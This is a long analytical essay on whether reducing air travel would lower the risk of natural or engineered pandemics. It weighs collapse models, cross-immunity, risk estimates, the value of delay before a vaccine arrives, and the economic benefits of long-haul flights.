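Rauch and Bar-Yam then rewired a share p of the links to random squares anywhere on the grid, much as an air route joins distant cities. These links let an aggressive strain escape its patch before the hosts there run out. The average τ rises with p, and beyond a critical value the system suddenly collapses, as aggressive strains replace the milder ones everywhere, use up the hosts and die out themselves. The critical value is the p above which hosts and pathogen have less than an even chance of coexisting for 100,000 generations.

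| Chance that infected hosts die per step (v) | Slow host growth (g = 0.05) | Medium (g = 0.1) | Fast (g = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 30% | No collapse |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 2% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 25% |

With v at 0.2, the critical share rises from 0.1% to 45% of links as hosts reproduce faster. Much of this difference comes from the size of the patches in which hosts live. An aggressive strain takes longer to use up the hosts in a large patch, so it has more chances to spread beyond it. Doubling the typical patch area lowers the critical share by a factor of about 2.8.

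Rauch and Bar-Yam also tried a version in which only the pathogen travels far, to a new random square each time, which is closer to an airborne disease. The system tolerated more mixing in this version. With v at 0.2, the critical values were 0.5% for slow host growth and 20% for medium growth, and there was no collapse with fast growth.

### From a possible threshold to a close one

The 2006 paper warned that growing global transport could take humanity across such a threshold with little warning, and called for limiting either transport or its effects. In *Transition to extinction*, Bar-Yam (2016) wrote that "human civilization may be approaching such a critical threshold". The essay's main example was Ebola, which had long stayed in isolated African villages but would eventually reach large cities as roads and airports improved. Bar-Yam suggested that few cases left West Africa in 2014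 partly because airlines had cancelled flights, though the effect was small in the models of those cancellations.

Bar-Yam admitted that nobody knew how close the threshold was, and that the analysis left out how people respond to epidemics. This caution is missing from *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, a note that Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) published as COVID-19 began to spread. They wrote that increasing transport had brought the world "close to a transition to conditions in which extinction becomes certain". They cited the 2006 model for this claim and gave no new estimate of where the threshold lies.

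The predicted outcome is also worse in the 2016 essay, where the entire host population dies. In the 2006 paper, the pathogen dies out beyond the threshold and the hosts suffer severe losses but only sometimes go extinct.

### Does the model describe people?

The most important difference between the model and human disease is that every infected host in the model eventually dies of the infection. Most people who catch influenza or COVID-19 recover and are immune for a time, so a very contagious strain runs out of susceptible people while most of the population is still alive. If a disease kills 1% of the people it infects, then by the final-size equation, raising its R0 from 3 to 10 would raise deaths in an uncontrolled epidemic only from 0.94% of the population to 1%. The disease would, however, spread faster and be much harder to control.

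Only transmissibility evolves in the model, while the death rate v stays fixed. Rauch and Bar-Yam explain that if v could evolve freely, it would fall as far as biology allowed, because a pathogen that keeps its host alive longer has more time to spread. The model therefore doesn't show that mixing makes infections more lethal. That conclusion requires a trade-off in which a pathogen can spread faster only by doing more harm, for example by multiplying faster inside the body. Such trade-offs are plausible for some diseases, but their strength varies, and if people pass on a virus before they feel ill, killing them two weeks later may do little to help it spread.

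The hosts in the model also regrow very quickly. With v at 0.2, an infection lasts five time steps on average, and an empty square with one healthy neighbour refills after 5 to 20 steps, depending on g. If the infection lasted five days, hosts would resettle an empty place within about three weeks, whereas human populations take decades to recover from heavy losses. Slower regrowth lowers the threshold in the table, so this difference is not reassuring in itself. But it does mean that a pandemic lasting two or three years would end before hosts and pathogens could repeatedly recolonise the same ground, as they do in the model's long contest between strains.

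The model also leaves out changes in people's behaviour. A disease that emptied whole towns would make survivors avoid travellers, with or without a government order, so the share of long-distance links would fall just when the aggressive strain depended on them to spread.

Finally, nobody has matched the model to real travel. A rewired link joins two squares permanently, whereas an air passenger visits a city for a few days, so there is no obvious way to convert 5 billion passengers a year into a value of p. The lowest critical value in the table is one link in 10,000, while at the other extreme no level of mixing causes a collapse. Depending on which row and column best describe humanity, the world could have crossed the threshold in the age of sail or be unable to cross it.

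The growth of air travel since 1950 has not caused a collapse, but this is a weak test of the model because a sudden transition could still come. The model predicts one warning sign, a rise in average transmissibility before the collapse. Neither the essay nor the note presents evidence that human pathogens have become more transmissible as travel has grown.

### Other work on mixing and virulence

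Other studies support the general idea. Boots and Sasaki (1999) also used a grid of hosts, but let virulence evolve, and found that pathogens became more virulent as more infections happened at a distance. Kerr and colleagues (2006) tested the idea in the laboratory with bacteria and a virus that infects them, divided among many small wells. The virus evolved to exploit its hosts more slowly when they moved the microbes only between neighbouring wells, but more aggressive viruses outcompeted the others when they moved the microbes between any wells. This is good evidence that the mechanism is real, but the virus bursts the cells it infects, so the experiment shares the assumption that infected hosts don't recover.

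*Host Mobility Drives Pathogen Competition in Spatially Structured Populations* (Poletto, Meloni and colleagues, 2013) simulated two strains in a network of 10,000 populations with an average of 10,000 people each. Both strains had the same R0, but one caused longer infections than the other. Anyone who recovered from either strain was immune to both. The study ran each scenario 2,000 times and counted how many populations each strain reached.

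When people travelled little, the slow strain won. R*, the reproduction number for whole populations, is proportional to how long people stay infectious. If R* is 0.8 for a strain with a five-day infection, it is 1.6 for a strain with the same R0 and a ten-day infection, so only the slow strain keeps spreading. When people travelled a lot, R* was far above 1 for both strains, and the fast strain won because it reached most places first and left few susceptible people for the slow one.

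Poletto and colleagues also ran the model on the worldwide airline network with two influenza-like strains. The fast strain won at every R0 they tested, from 1.1 to 4. Air travel may therefore favour infections with a short cycle, which double more quickly and leave less time to respond. This is a disadvantage of a connected world, but it is little evidence about lethality, because an infection can be short if the patient either recovers quickly or dies. The strains in this model also didn't mutate, so it shows which of two existing strains would win, not what would evolve.

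The crossover between the two outcomes came at very low levels of travel unless R0 was close to 1. If real travel is well above that level, halving the number of flights would probably still leave the fast strain ahead.

### The precautionary argument

Norman and colleagues have a second argument, which doesn't need the grid model. They treat pandemics as a problem of *ruin*, meaning a loss from which nobody can recover. If each pandemic has a probability r of ending humanity, the chance of surviving n of them is

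(1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 1 in 1,000, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving 100 pandemics, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 and almost no chance of surviving 10,000. Even a small risk becomes a near certainty if repeated often enough. Norman and colleagues conclude that governments shouldn't apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to such risks, and should restrict movement early, accepting the cost, while a new pathogen's properties are still uncertain.

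They add that early estimates tend to be too low, because superspreading means a small sample of cases will often understate R0, and because deaths lag behind infections. These are fair points, but early fatality estimates can also be too high, because doctors miss mild cases.

The formula assumes that r never falls. If each pandemic were 1% less likely to end humanity than the one before, the chance of surviving them all would level off at about 90% as their number grew. Better vaccines and surveillance could plausibly lower r that quickly, but new technology could also raise it.

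A harder problem is that the argument shows why lowering r would be valuable but not which policies would lower it. A travel cut that only delays a pandemic leaves r unchanged unless people use the extra time well. Less travel might even raise r if it left some populations without immunity to common diseases or slowed vaccine research, so precaution could also be a reason not to cut travel.

Norman and colleagues ask only for temporary limits early in an outbreak, although their claim about rising connectivity would, if true, support a permanent cut in travel. The experience of Australia, New Zealand and Taiwan with COVID-19 supports early action at the border much more strongly than it supports flying less between outbreaks.

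### How a mild strain can protect against a severe one

The opposite view is that long-distance travel can reduce the danger by spreading *cross-immunity*, the partial protection that infection with one strain gives against a related one. For example, infection in the spring wave of the 1918 pandemic gave some protection against the autumn wave. Freethink's *Air travel could be stopping the next plague* describes a 2019 model by University of Oxford researchers in which a mild strain spreads first and a severe one follows. The researchers varied the amount of travel between populations and the strength of cross-immunity. In the model, frequent travel carried the mild strain to more populations, so major epidemics of the severe strain became less likely and could also be smaller.

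*The effect of the definition of ‘pandemic’ on quantitative assessments* gives a formula for the protection. Let F be the share of a population that caught the first strain and α the strength of cross-immunity, from 0 for none to 1 for complete protection. The second strain's reproduction number is then

R = R0 × (1 − α × F)

In that paper's simulations, the first strain has an R0 of 2, so it infects about 80% of a population. The second has an R0 of 3. The table shows how the strength of cross-immunity affects the second strain. The last column assumes that having had the first strain reduces a person's chance of catching the second by the percentage shown.

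| Cross-immunity | Reproduction number of the second strain | Chance that one case takes hold | Share infected if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 67% | 94% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 56% | 85% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 45% | 69% |
| 70% | 1.3 | 25% | 34% |
| 84% or more | 1 or lower | None | Almost nobody |

Suppose there are ten regions and cross-immunity is 90%. If the mild strain has reached only one of them, a case of the severe strain in a random region has a 60% chance of starting an epidemic. If the mild strain has reached all ten, the severe strain can't start an epidemic anywhere.

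This comparison leaves out that travel also spreads the severe strain. With almost no travel, the severe epidemic would probably stay in the region where it started. With frequent travel, it would spread, but the mild strain would have spread first. The worst combination is a long period of little contact followed by a sudden increase, because the severe strain can then reach populations that the mild one never did.

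The formula also assumes that immune people are scattered at random through the population. Epidemics tend to infect people with many contacts first, who are also the most likely to spread the next strain, so immunity from infection might protect a population better than the formula suggests. But *Outbreak dynamics and population vulnerability in stochastic epidemic models on networks* (2026) found that this advantage depends heavily on the structure of the contact network, and that in some networks randomly distributed immunity protects better.

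### How much protection influenza gives

The size of the benefit depends on how strong cross-immunity is. *Dynamic interactions of influenza viruses in Hong Kong during 1998-2018* estimated it from two decades of case records. Infection with H1N1 influenza gave about 40% as much protection against H3N2 as an infection gives against its own subtype. Between H1N1 and influenza B, which are more distantly related, the figure was 20% to 30%. H3N2 gave only weak protection against H1N1 or influenza B. Some earlier studies found little or no cross-immunity between influenza types, possibly because they measured antibodies at a single point in time and so missed protection that fades or that comes from other parts of the immune system.

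One of those other parts is the T cell, which recognises proteins inside the virus. *Intermediate levels of vaccination coverage may minimize seasonal influenza outbreaks* points out that these proteins vary little between influenza subtypes, so people may have some resistance even to a new pandemic strain.

In the table above, 40% cross-immunity would do fairly little against a strain with an R0 of 3, but it does much more against a typical influenza. Suppose two successive strains both have an R0 of 1.5. If the first infects 58% of people and gives 40% cross-immunity, the second strain's reproduction number falls to 1.15. One imported case then has a 13% chance of taking hold instead of 33%, and an epidemic infects about 24% of the population instead of 58%. If travel determined whether the first strain had reached a country, that travel could prevent more infections with the second strain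 than any travel restriction short of near-complete isolation.

The Oxford result is a strong argument against isolating populations for decades, but a weak one against flying somewhat less. Halving air travel would be unlikely to deprive most people of their cross-immunity, because mild strains cross borders in the same way as severe ones. A cut too small to keep out a pandemic is also too small to keep out seasonal influenza, which would still reach every well-connected country, perhaps a few days later.

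Mild infections can provide immunity, but they also kill some people. *Intermediate levels of vaccination coverage may minimize seasonal influenza outbreaks* suggests that vaccinating against seasonal influenza could weaken protection against a pandemic strain by preventing the infections that would have provided it. Few doctors would want people to catch influenza every winter for this reason, or would favor using air travel to spread it.

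The 2009 pandemic is the usual example of cross-immunity. Big Think's *Increased air travel may decrease the chances of a global pandemic* reports that cross-immunity helps explain why the virus did less damage than expected. There is good evidence that some people were already immune, but age mattered more than travel. Blood tests showed that older people often had antibodies, so Apolloni and colleagues assumed in their model that 9.6% of adults in Europe were immune and only 4.4% in Mexico, where the population is younger. In the model, this immunity made it noticeably harder for the virus to spread between European populations but barely changed the result for Mexico. Older people probably got their immunity from related viruses that had circulated decades earlier, when people flew far less.

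The Oxford researchers also suggested that cross-immunity may be one reason no pandemic as severe as that of 1918 has happened since. That is possible, but there have been only a few pandemics in that time. Antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows influenza, better nursing and the absence of a world war could also explain this.

Big Think notes that the researchers regard the model as simple and make an exception for pathogens that are wholly new to humans. COVID-19, which appeared soon afterwards, largely fell under this exception. The world's population was the most widely travelled in history, and travel spread the virus across the world long before it spread any useful immunity.

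### Counting regions or counting epidemics

In the Oxford model, more travel can make severe epidemics less likely, while *The effect of the definition of ‘pandemic’ on quantitative assessments* finds that it generally makes pandemics more likely, even with cross-immunity. The results differ partly because the studies count different outcomes. The Oxford researchers counted any major epidemic of the severe strain. In the later paper's test of cross-immunity, a pandemic requires an epidemic in all ten regions, which is impossible without travel. The probability of such a pandemic generally rose with travel, and rose faster when cross-immunity was weak.

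The definition matters even for a single strain. The model has ten regions of 1,000 people each, with direct travel between every pair, and a disease with an R0 of 2. The outbreak starts with one infected person, so it has a 50% chance of dying out before causing an epidemic. The next table, calculated with the paper's equations, shows the effect of a 90% cut in travel under two definitions.

| Definition of a pandemic | Chance with normal travel | Chance with a 90% cut |
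|---|---|---|
| At least two regions have epidemics | 50% | 20% |
| All ten regions have epidemics | 47% | Less than 0.01% |

The cut reduces the risk by a little over half under the first definition and nearly eliminates it under the second. The second definition is closer to what matters for a global catastrophe, since people in regions the disease spares would be able to help the others.

But the regions are tiny. If each had a million people and the same travel rate per person, an epidemic would send out a thousand times as many infected travellers. The 90% cut would then make almost no difference under either definition, and the chance of a pandemic would stay at 50%. The paper likewise finds that in well-connected networks with a lot of travel, only an extreme cut changes the probability much. Smaller cuts also help if all travel passes through one hub.

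In the same model, differences in public health between countries can protect some of them. In this version, five regions have a higher transmission rate than the other five, while the average stays the same. If the disease starts in a high-transmission region, a small gap makes a pandemic in all ten regions more likely, because the badly affected regions export more cases. A large gap makes it less likely, because the better-protected regions can stop imported cases from spreading. The paper likens the large gap to Ebola in 2014, which richer countries contained, and little or no gap to COVID-19, which people could spread before they had symptoms.

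### Epidemics after long isolation

Some infections can survive only in large, connected populations. Measles needs about 500,000 people living in close contact, or it runs out of people to infect, according to the Center for Global Development's *New Age of Pandemics*. These diseases took hold in the linked cities of Europe and Asia, where most people caught them in childhood and the survivors were immune. The peoples of the Americas, an extreme case of isolation, had no contact with them for at least 10,000 years.

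The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks* (2019) reports that an illness resembling influenza devastated the peoples of the Antilles soon after Columbus returned in 1493. Smallpox then killed half of the populations it affected in 16th-century Mexico, and epidemics continued for two centuries. The historian William McNeill thought the indigenous population had been roughly 20 to 25 times larger before contact, which would mean a loss of 95% or 96%, far worse than the Black Death. These estimates are very uncertain, and war, forced labour and hunger also killed many people, so disease may not account for the whole decline.

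Epidemics are worse in populations that lack immunity because adults fall ill as well as children, so few people are left to nurse the sick, fetch water or harvest food. When several new diseases arrive within a few years, people who survive one may die of the next. The losses in Western Samoa in 1918 show that a remote society with regular shipping could still be very vulnerable to a strain of influenza.

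These cases seem to support both sides. Travel carried the diseases to the Americas, and permanent isolation would have kept them out, but long isolation had also made the people there unusually vulnerable. The practical question is therefore whether isolation can last. A population that expects to meet the rest of the world eventually is safer encountering diseases after vaccination, as most New Zealanders did with COVID-19, than unprepared.

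Freethink argues that nothing like the epidemics in the Americas can happen again, because every continent is now connected. This seems right for large populations and the common diseases that already circulate among them, but it is too strong as a general claim. A few small groups still avoid outside contact and remain at risk. Connections between continents also offer no such protection against a virus that is new to everyone. Nor can travel maintain immunity to diseases that have disappeared, such as smallpox. Vaccination eradicated it, and most people alive today have had neither the disease nor the vaccine.

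Halving air travel would not recreate the isolation of the Americas. Any country of several million people could still sustain measles on its own if nobody were vaccinated, and visitors would keep bringing in new strains of influenza. In a refuge of a few hundred people, however, after decades without contact, children would have met almost none of the world's common infections, so residents would need vaccines before rejoining survivors elsewhere.

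### Which pathogens each effect applies to

Cross-immunity matters most for pathogens with many circulating relatives, above all influenza. Even there the benefit is unreliable, because a new strain may differ so much from the old ones that earlier infections give little protection.

When a virus has just jumped from animals to people, long-distance mixing has not had time to make it deadlier or to widen immunity. Its initial lethality reflects its history in another species, and people have little or no immunity to it. Travel mainly determines how fast it spreads. The virus may evolve once it has infected millions of people, but by then it is already in most countries, and cutting long-distance travel would do little to control which strains survive.

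The collapse model fits best where hosts rarely recover, can't change their behaviour and have no medicine. Rauch and Bar-Yam suggest that it may also apply to invasive species, and it is probably a better guide to wildlife than to people. Among human diseases, untreated HIV fits the model better than most. Infected people don't clear the virus, can pass it on for years and nearly always die of it. But it spreads through a few kinds of contact that people can make safer, and drugs now keep patients alive and stop them from infecting others. An airborne disease with the same long, fatal infection would be much more dangerous, whether or not travel had helped it to evolve.

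A pathogen designed to cause harm could avoid both effects. It could be lethal without first evolving in a well-connected population, and different enough from natural strains that earlier infections would give no protection.

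## Engineered pathogens and the value of extra time

Most writers on existential risk think that an engineered pathogen (one that people have made or altered) is more likely than a natural one to end civilisation. Cutting travel could give people more time to respond to such a pathogen, though it wouldn't stop anyone from creating one. The value of the extra time depends on what people could do with it.

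### Why engineered pathogens cause more concern

Humanity's long survival suggests that natural diseases are unlikely to cause extinction. People have existed for roughly 3,000 centuries. With a 0.1% risk of extinction from natural causes each century, they would have had only a 5% chance of surviving this long, so Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that the natural risk must be lower. Humanity's own record is weaker evidence than it seems, because only survivors can make this calculation, but disease has rarely wiped out other mammals either. The only confirmed case is a rat species on Christmas Island, according to Thorstad's *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023). Engineered pathogens are too new to have a similar record. The argument also covers only extinction, and Ord thinks most of the remaining natural risk comes from a permanent collapse of civilization.

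Evolution is another reason. As Millett and Snyder-Beattie note in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, some diseases kill nearly everyone they infect without treatment, and others reach almost every community on Earth, but no known disease combines the worst of every trait. If a pathogen can spread faster only by doing more harm, natural selection will tend not to produce the deadliest combinations. People who wanted to cause harm might create them deliberately. Biotechnology is also becoming cheaper and easier to use, so more people could misuse it. In another paper, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, Millett and Snyder-Beattie attribute "the vast majority" of global catastrophic biological risk to human agency.

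### How large is the risk?

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. These are personal judgements, which Ord supports with the spread of biotechnology and the history of laboratory accidents and weapons programmes. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks to estimate the chance of extinction by 2100.

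Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought that survey unreliable and added two calculations. The first starts from a risk assessment's estimate that research on dangerous pathogens in the United States has a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of accidentally causing a pandemic. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied the result by four to include other countries. They assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would become an existential catastrophe.

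Their second calculation extrapolates from past attacks. In data on chemical and biological terrorism, each tenfold increase in casualties makes an attack about three times rarer, so the chance that an attack kills more than x people is roughly

x^(−0.5)

The estimated chance that an attack kills at least five billion people is about 1 in 70,000. If there is one attack a year, and a tenth of attacks that large lead to extinction, the annual risk of extinction is about 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.5 in a million.

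A forecasting tournament in 2022 compared experts with *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of short-range prediction. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports the median answers. The organisers asked about extinction in separate surveys that did not collect written reasons, so that participants would not spread dangerous ideas.

| Source | Engineered or human-caused | Natural | Outcome |
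|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10,000 | Existential catastrophe within a century |
| 2008 conference survey | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2,000 | Extinction by 2100 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, research accidents and misuse | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | No estimate | Existential catastrophe within a century |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, past attacks and wars | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,000 | No estimate | Extinction within a century |
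| Williams, biological risk experts | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Extinction by 2100 |
| Williams, superforecasters | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 56,000 | Extinction by 2100 |

The highest estimate for engineered pathogens is about 20,000 times the lowest. Every source that estimated both risks put the engineered one higher, but this pattern is less consistent for smaller disasters. For a pandemic that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the superforecasters gave 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones, while the experts gave 3% for engineered and 0.85% for natural.

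Little evidence supports any of these numbers. Only seven biological risk experts completed the tournament's final survey, and the organisers had recruited some of the experts for their interest in existential risk. The superforecasters have mostly been tested on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which checked the tournament's early results, found that the superforecasters had underestimated progress in AI even more than the experts had. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their one-in-10,000 assumption "somewhat arbitrary", and their second method extrapolates from attacks with at most thousands of casualties to one that kills five billion people.

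Thorstad argues that Ord gives hardly any support for his figure of 1 in 30. Laboratory leaks and weapons programmes show that biology can cause great harm, but Ord doesn't explain how that harm would become existential. Thorstad also cites an expert who concluded that the Soviet programme, the largest on record, never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. This is a good criticism of the number, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, since future biotechnology may be much more capable. Thorstad's objection to the estimate for natural pandemics is weaker. Thorstad points out that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would probably not include an existential catastrophe, but the risk comes from much deadlier natural diseases.

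Newer surveys cover smaller, nearer events. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median annual risk of 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters about the risk in 2028 and also got a median of 0.3%, with the middle half of answers between 0.005% and 1%. The median fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after a trial found that language models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant help in the laboratory. Models have improved greatly since then. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would be far smaller than COVID-19, so these surveys are of little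 use for estimating the risk of extinction.

The estimates also don't show how much flying less would help. Several teams in the tournament listed travel as something that could make natural pandemics worse by speeding up their spread, but nobody estimated the risk with half as much travel. Williams suggests asking forecasters how particular policies would change the risk. Until someone does, even the estimate of 1 in 30 only supports reducing the risk in general, not any particular way of doing it.

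### Pandemics that people notice and pandemics that they don't

The biologist Kevin Esvelt distinguishes fast, obvious pandemics from ones that spread widely before anyone recognises the threat. They are called "wildfire" and "stealth" pandemics in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

In a wildfire pandemic, people fall ill soon after infection, so governments can restrict travel while many countries are still free of the disease. The delay formula then applies as it does to influenza. The main danger is how fast the disease spreads. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) gives the example of the Omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected a quarter of the United States and up to half of Europe within 100 days of first being sequenced.

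HIV shows how far a disease can spread unnoticed. It had been in the United States for about 12 years when doctors there first described AIDS in 1981, so a travel ban at that point would have come far too late.

A permanent reduction in travel has the advantage of working before anyone discovers the disease. If infections doubled once a year, halving travel would delay the disease by about a year, and a newly infected country would have roughly half as many cases when doctors recognised it. That could make control easier and give more people access to later treatments. But the country would lose this benefit after another year of unchecked growth, and the disease would already be present in most of the world.

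A deliberate release need not start in one place, which weakens any measure that works by slowing spread from a single origin.

### How close is a vaccine in 100 days?

Governments and companies set up the 100 Days Mission after COVID-19 to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Ord notes in *The Precipice Revisited* that experts had expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one. He describes vaccines as the eventual way out of a pandemic that changes in behaviour can't suppress, and writes that other measures "buy us the time to get to the vaccines".

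The target remains out of reach for many diseases, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). The United States, Britain, Germany and France have all cut funding for international health and research, and treatments have suffered most. The secretariat will close in March 2027 unless governments extend its mandate. It expects AI to speed up the design of vaccines and drugs but warns that similar tools could make dangerous pathogens easier to create.

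The current Ebola outbreak has tested this idea. Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, report that volunteers received the first experimental vaccines 80 days after the DRC reported its first case. These were early trials, which mainly test safety. *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (Epicentre, 2026) reports that the trial of whether vaccines prevent the disease began on 26 October. That was 164 days after the outbreak was declared, and the trial started with a vaccine licensed against a related virus. The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo virus was added on day 199, according to *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (CEPI, 2026). No vaccine against the virus had been approved by then.

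Even a vaccine approved on day 100 would protect few people that day. Esvelt writes that scientists can design a vaccine within 24 hours of sequencing a virus, but that testing, manufacturing and especially distribution take much longer.

### What 13 or 26 days are worth

To see the value of delay, suppose a country of ten million people faces a deadlier strain of the influenza from the earlier examples. Its R0 is still 1.5, but it kills one in ten of the people it infects. Without a travel cut, local spread begins with one infectious person on the day vaccine work starts. A 90% cut in travel delays the start of local spread by 13 days, and a 99% cut delays it by 26 days.

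Everyone who has escaped infection becomes fully immune on the vaccine date. This assumption is very optimistic, but it makes the effect of timing easy to see. In some rows, local measures lower the reproduction number from 1.5 to 1.2 between the first local case and the vaccine's arrival, which requires preventing only one infection in five.

| Vaccine date | Local measures | Infected with no delay | Infected with a 13-day delay | Infected with a 26-day delay |
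|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 50 | No | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| Day 100 | No | 55% | 40% | 12% |
| Day 150 | No | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Day 100 | Yes | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Day 150 | Yes | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Day 200 | Yes | 23% | 17% | 10% |
| Day 365 | Yes | 31% | 31% | 31% |

If the vaccine arrives on day 100 and there are no local measures, about 545,000 people die. A 13-day delay saves about 140,000 people and a 26-day delay about 420,000. If the vaccine arrives on day 150, the epidemic is nearly over by then, and even the 26-day delay saves fewer than 2,000 people, falling to none if the vaccine arrives on day 365.

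One extra day of delay saves the people who would otherwise have caught the disease on the last day before the vaccine. Near the peak, around day 80, that is 2.3% of the population, or 23,000 deaths. A day of delay saves fewer people early in the epidemic, when few catch the disease each day, and late in the epidemic, when few are left to catch it.

Permanently halving travel delays the disease by only about four days. With a vaccine on day 100, this would save around 24,000 people, or 4% of those who would have died. The benefit is substantial, but it depends on the vaccine arriving within the few weeks when most infections happen. Getting the vaccine ready four days sooner would save the same number in this country and would also help the country where the outbreak began.

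With a vaccine on day 100, local measures prevent nearly all deaths, reducing them from 545,000 to about 760 without any cut in travel. Adding a 26-day delay from reduced travel saves only another 640 people. If the vaccine slips to day 200, local measures alone leave about 230,000 deaths, and the longer delay prevents around 130,000 of them. Without local measures, the same delay would be useless with a vaccine that late.

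These delays assume that the disease keeps growing at its normal rate abroad. If other countries also brought the reproduction number down to 1.2, a 90% cut in travel would delay the disease by 32 days instead of 13. But a real vaccination campaign would take weeks or months, so the rows with later dates are probably closer to what would happen if a vaccine were approved on day 100.

The calculation also depends on the vaccine working. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that stronger health systems would reduce deaths from smaller biological attacks by 20% but existential risk by only 1%, because they expected the worst pathogens to be designed to defeat medical treatment. If no vaccine or treatment ever worked, delay would save lives only by giving people time to reduce contact or protect themselves in other ways.

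### Could a few weeks prevent a collapse?

Esvelt argues that a society would break down if essential workers became unable or unwilling to keep food, water and power flowing, which could happen before the disease had killed most of its people. In the example without local measures, about 6% of the population is infectious at the peak. Most services could probably cope with that many people off sick, but if the disease killed one in ten of those infected, many healthy workers might also stay at home. Local measures reduce the peak to about 1.5%, which would make both kinds of absence easier to manage.

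Delay might also stagger the epidemics enough for one region to help another. The worst period, when at least half as many people are infectious as at the peak, lasts about 23 days. Two regions' worst periods don't overlap if their epidemics are 26 days apart, but they overlap for about ten days if the epidemics are 13 days apart, and for about 19 days if the epidemics are four days apart.

But cutting travel everywhere by the same percentage wouldn't create those gaps between most regions. If the disease reaches Europe and North America directly from Asia, a 90% cut delays both epidemics by 13 days, and they still peak together. The gap grows only between the source and other regions, and between regions the disease reaches directly and those it reaches through another region. Most large regions have direct flights to one another, so the extra help would come mainly while the source was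 in crisis and other regions were not yet. Governments expecting their own epidemic within weeks might also keep their supplies at home.

To keep working for longer, some regions would have to cut travel much more than others, or combine a cut with quarantine and local control. A few weeks' warning could then be enough for an island or another possible refuge to close its border. It could also be enough to hand out masks already in warehouses, stock up on medicines and arrange for power-station crews to live on site. A few weeks is much too short to build factories for protective equipment or replace a lost source of food.

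Past plagues give some reason to doubt that collapse is so finely balanced. Ord, quoted by Thorstad, points out that the great plagues killed 25% to 50% of the people in whole regions without causing a continent-wide collapse of civilisation. Modern cities depend much more on distant suppliers, so they might fail at a lower death rate, but they also have more knowledge and wealth to recover with. A delay of a few weeks could prevent collapse if essential services were close to failing and people had a plan ready to keep them going, but it would only postpone collapse if the disease would overwhelm those services anyway.

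## What less travel would cost, and the alternatives

A permanent cut in long-distance travel would impose losses every year, but the delay it causes in a disease's spread would matter only during a pandemic. Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on what people lose by flying less and on what else the same money could do.

### What long-distance flights bring

Airlines add routes to cities that are already growing, so it is hard to tell whether flights cause growth. Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott (2018), in *Long-Range Growth*, used crew regulations to get around this problem. Flights of more than 12 hours, or about 6,000 miles, needed extra pilots and crew, which made airlines less willing to fly routes just over that distance. Milan, 5,650 miles from Shanghai, gained a direct flight there in 2003, while Madrid, 6,350 miles away, had none before 2016. Which side of the limit a city falls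 on has little to do with its economic prospects, so comparing cities just inside and just outside it is close to a natural experiment.

The study measured economic activity by the brightness of night lights in satellite images. Airports with more potential destinations just inside the limit gained more long-haul routes, and the places around them brightened faster between 1992 and 2010. In a 2016 version of the study, Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott gave two estimates of how much of the median location's growth came from added connections, about 3% and about 6%. They found no sign that places around the airports gained at the expense of nearby areas.

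Companies in cities just inside the limit were also more likely to own businesses in each other's cities. In about three quarters of these extra links, a company in a rich country owned one in a middle-income country. The poorest cities, such as Vientiane in Laos, gained almost nothing, because airlines didn't add flights there even when the distance was favourable.

These results come from comparing cities. A company that invested in Shanghai because of a direct flight might otherwise have invested in Jakarta, so a worldwide cut in flying could cost less than the local effects suggest. But the study is good evidence that meeting in person helps people do business, even though they can transfer money without flying.

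Ploszaj (2025), in *Air travel and research collaboration*, applied the same 6,000-mile method to scientific collaboration. In 2014, researchers near a pair of airports just over the limit wrote about three fewer papers together than those near a pair just under it, after adjusting for how much research each area produced. The average for all pairs was 15.5 papers, though 80% of pairs had none. There was no clear effect in 1989, before the limit had much influence on airline routes, which supports the idea that flights caused the difference. The effect faded beyond about 150 miles from an airport.

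Video calls have improved greatly since 2014, so losing a flight may now do less harm to a collaboration. Older evidence suggests the effect was larger when the alternatives were worse. *The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge* studied the arrival of passenger jets in the United States. Between 1951 and 1966, travel times between places more than 2,000 kilometres apart fell by an average of 41%. This fall explained a third of the increase in the spread of knowledge, measured by patent citations.

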